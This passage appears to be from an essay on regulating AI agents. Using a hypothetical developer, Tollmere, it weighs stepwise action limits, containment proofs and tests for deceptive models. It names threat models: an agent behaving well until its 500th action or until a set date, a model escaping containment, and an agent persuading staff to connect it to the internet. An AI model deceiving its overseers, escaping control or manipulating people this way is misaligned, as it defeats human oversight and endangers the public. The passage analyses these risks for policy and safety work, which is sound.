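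*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a more gradual approach. In its simplest form, if people know that every sequence of up to *T* − 1 actions has very low risk, they can treat sequences of *T* actions as low risk and let the agent take that many without human intervention. This is a sensible way to limit ordinary mistakes that build up over time, but an agent that is waiting until its 500th action to cause harm would look safe after 499. Osogami also warns that an agent could behave well until a set date, by which time its developer has already deployed it.

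Tollmere could instead try to prove that the first stage is safe without running it, by showing that its closed network would contain the agent whatever it tried. The Google DeepMind review shows how easily such an argument can go wrong. The company assumed in its case that an AI under normal oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The reviewers cited the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. An agent with access to a similar update system might not need much stealth either.

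Evidence about the agent's internal workings might help too. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving a developer 100 models, an unknown number of which are deceptive, and asking it to identify the deceptive ones by examining their internals while all the models give the same answers to questions. The test could use small models that would cause little damage if they escaped. But in 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on model internals that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Success with small models also might not carry over to Tollmere's agent.

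So this case doesn't refute the strict view or the view that a developer must prove each stage safe before starting it. Both rule out the training run if Tollmere can't prove it safe. They differ only if Tollmere has excellent evidence about its closed network but little about the agent. A regulator that requires proof for each stage could then allow a run on that network, while a ban on building such agents would still forbid it. To justify the run, Tollmere would also need evidence about its own staff, because an agent that can't reach the internet might persuade someone to connect it.
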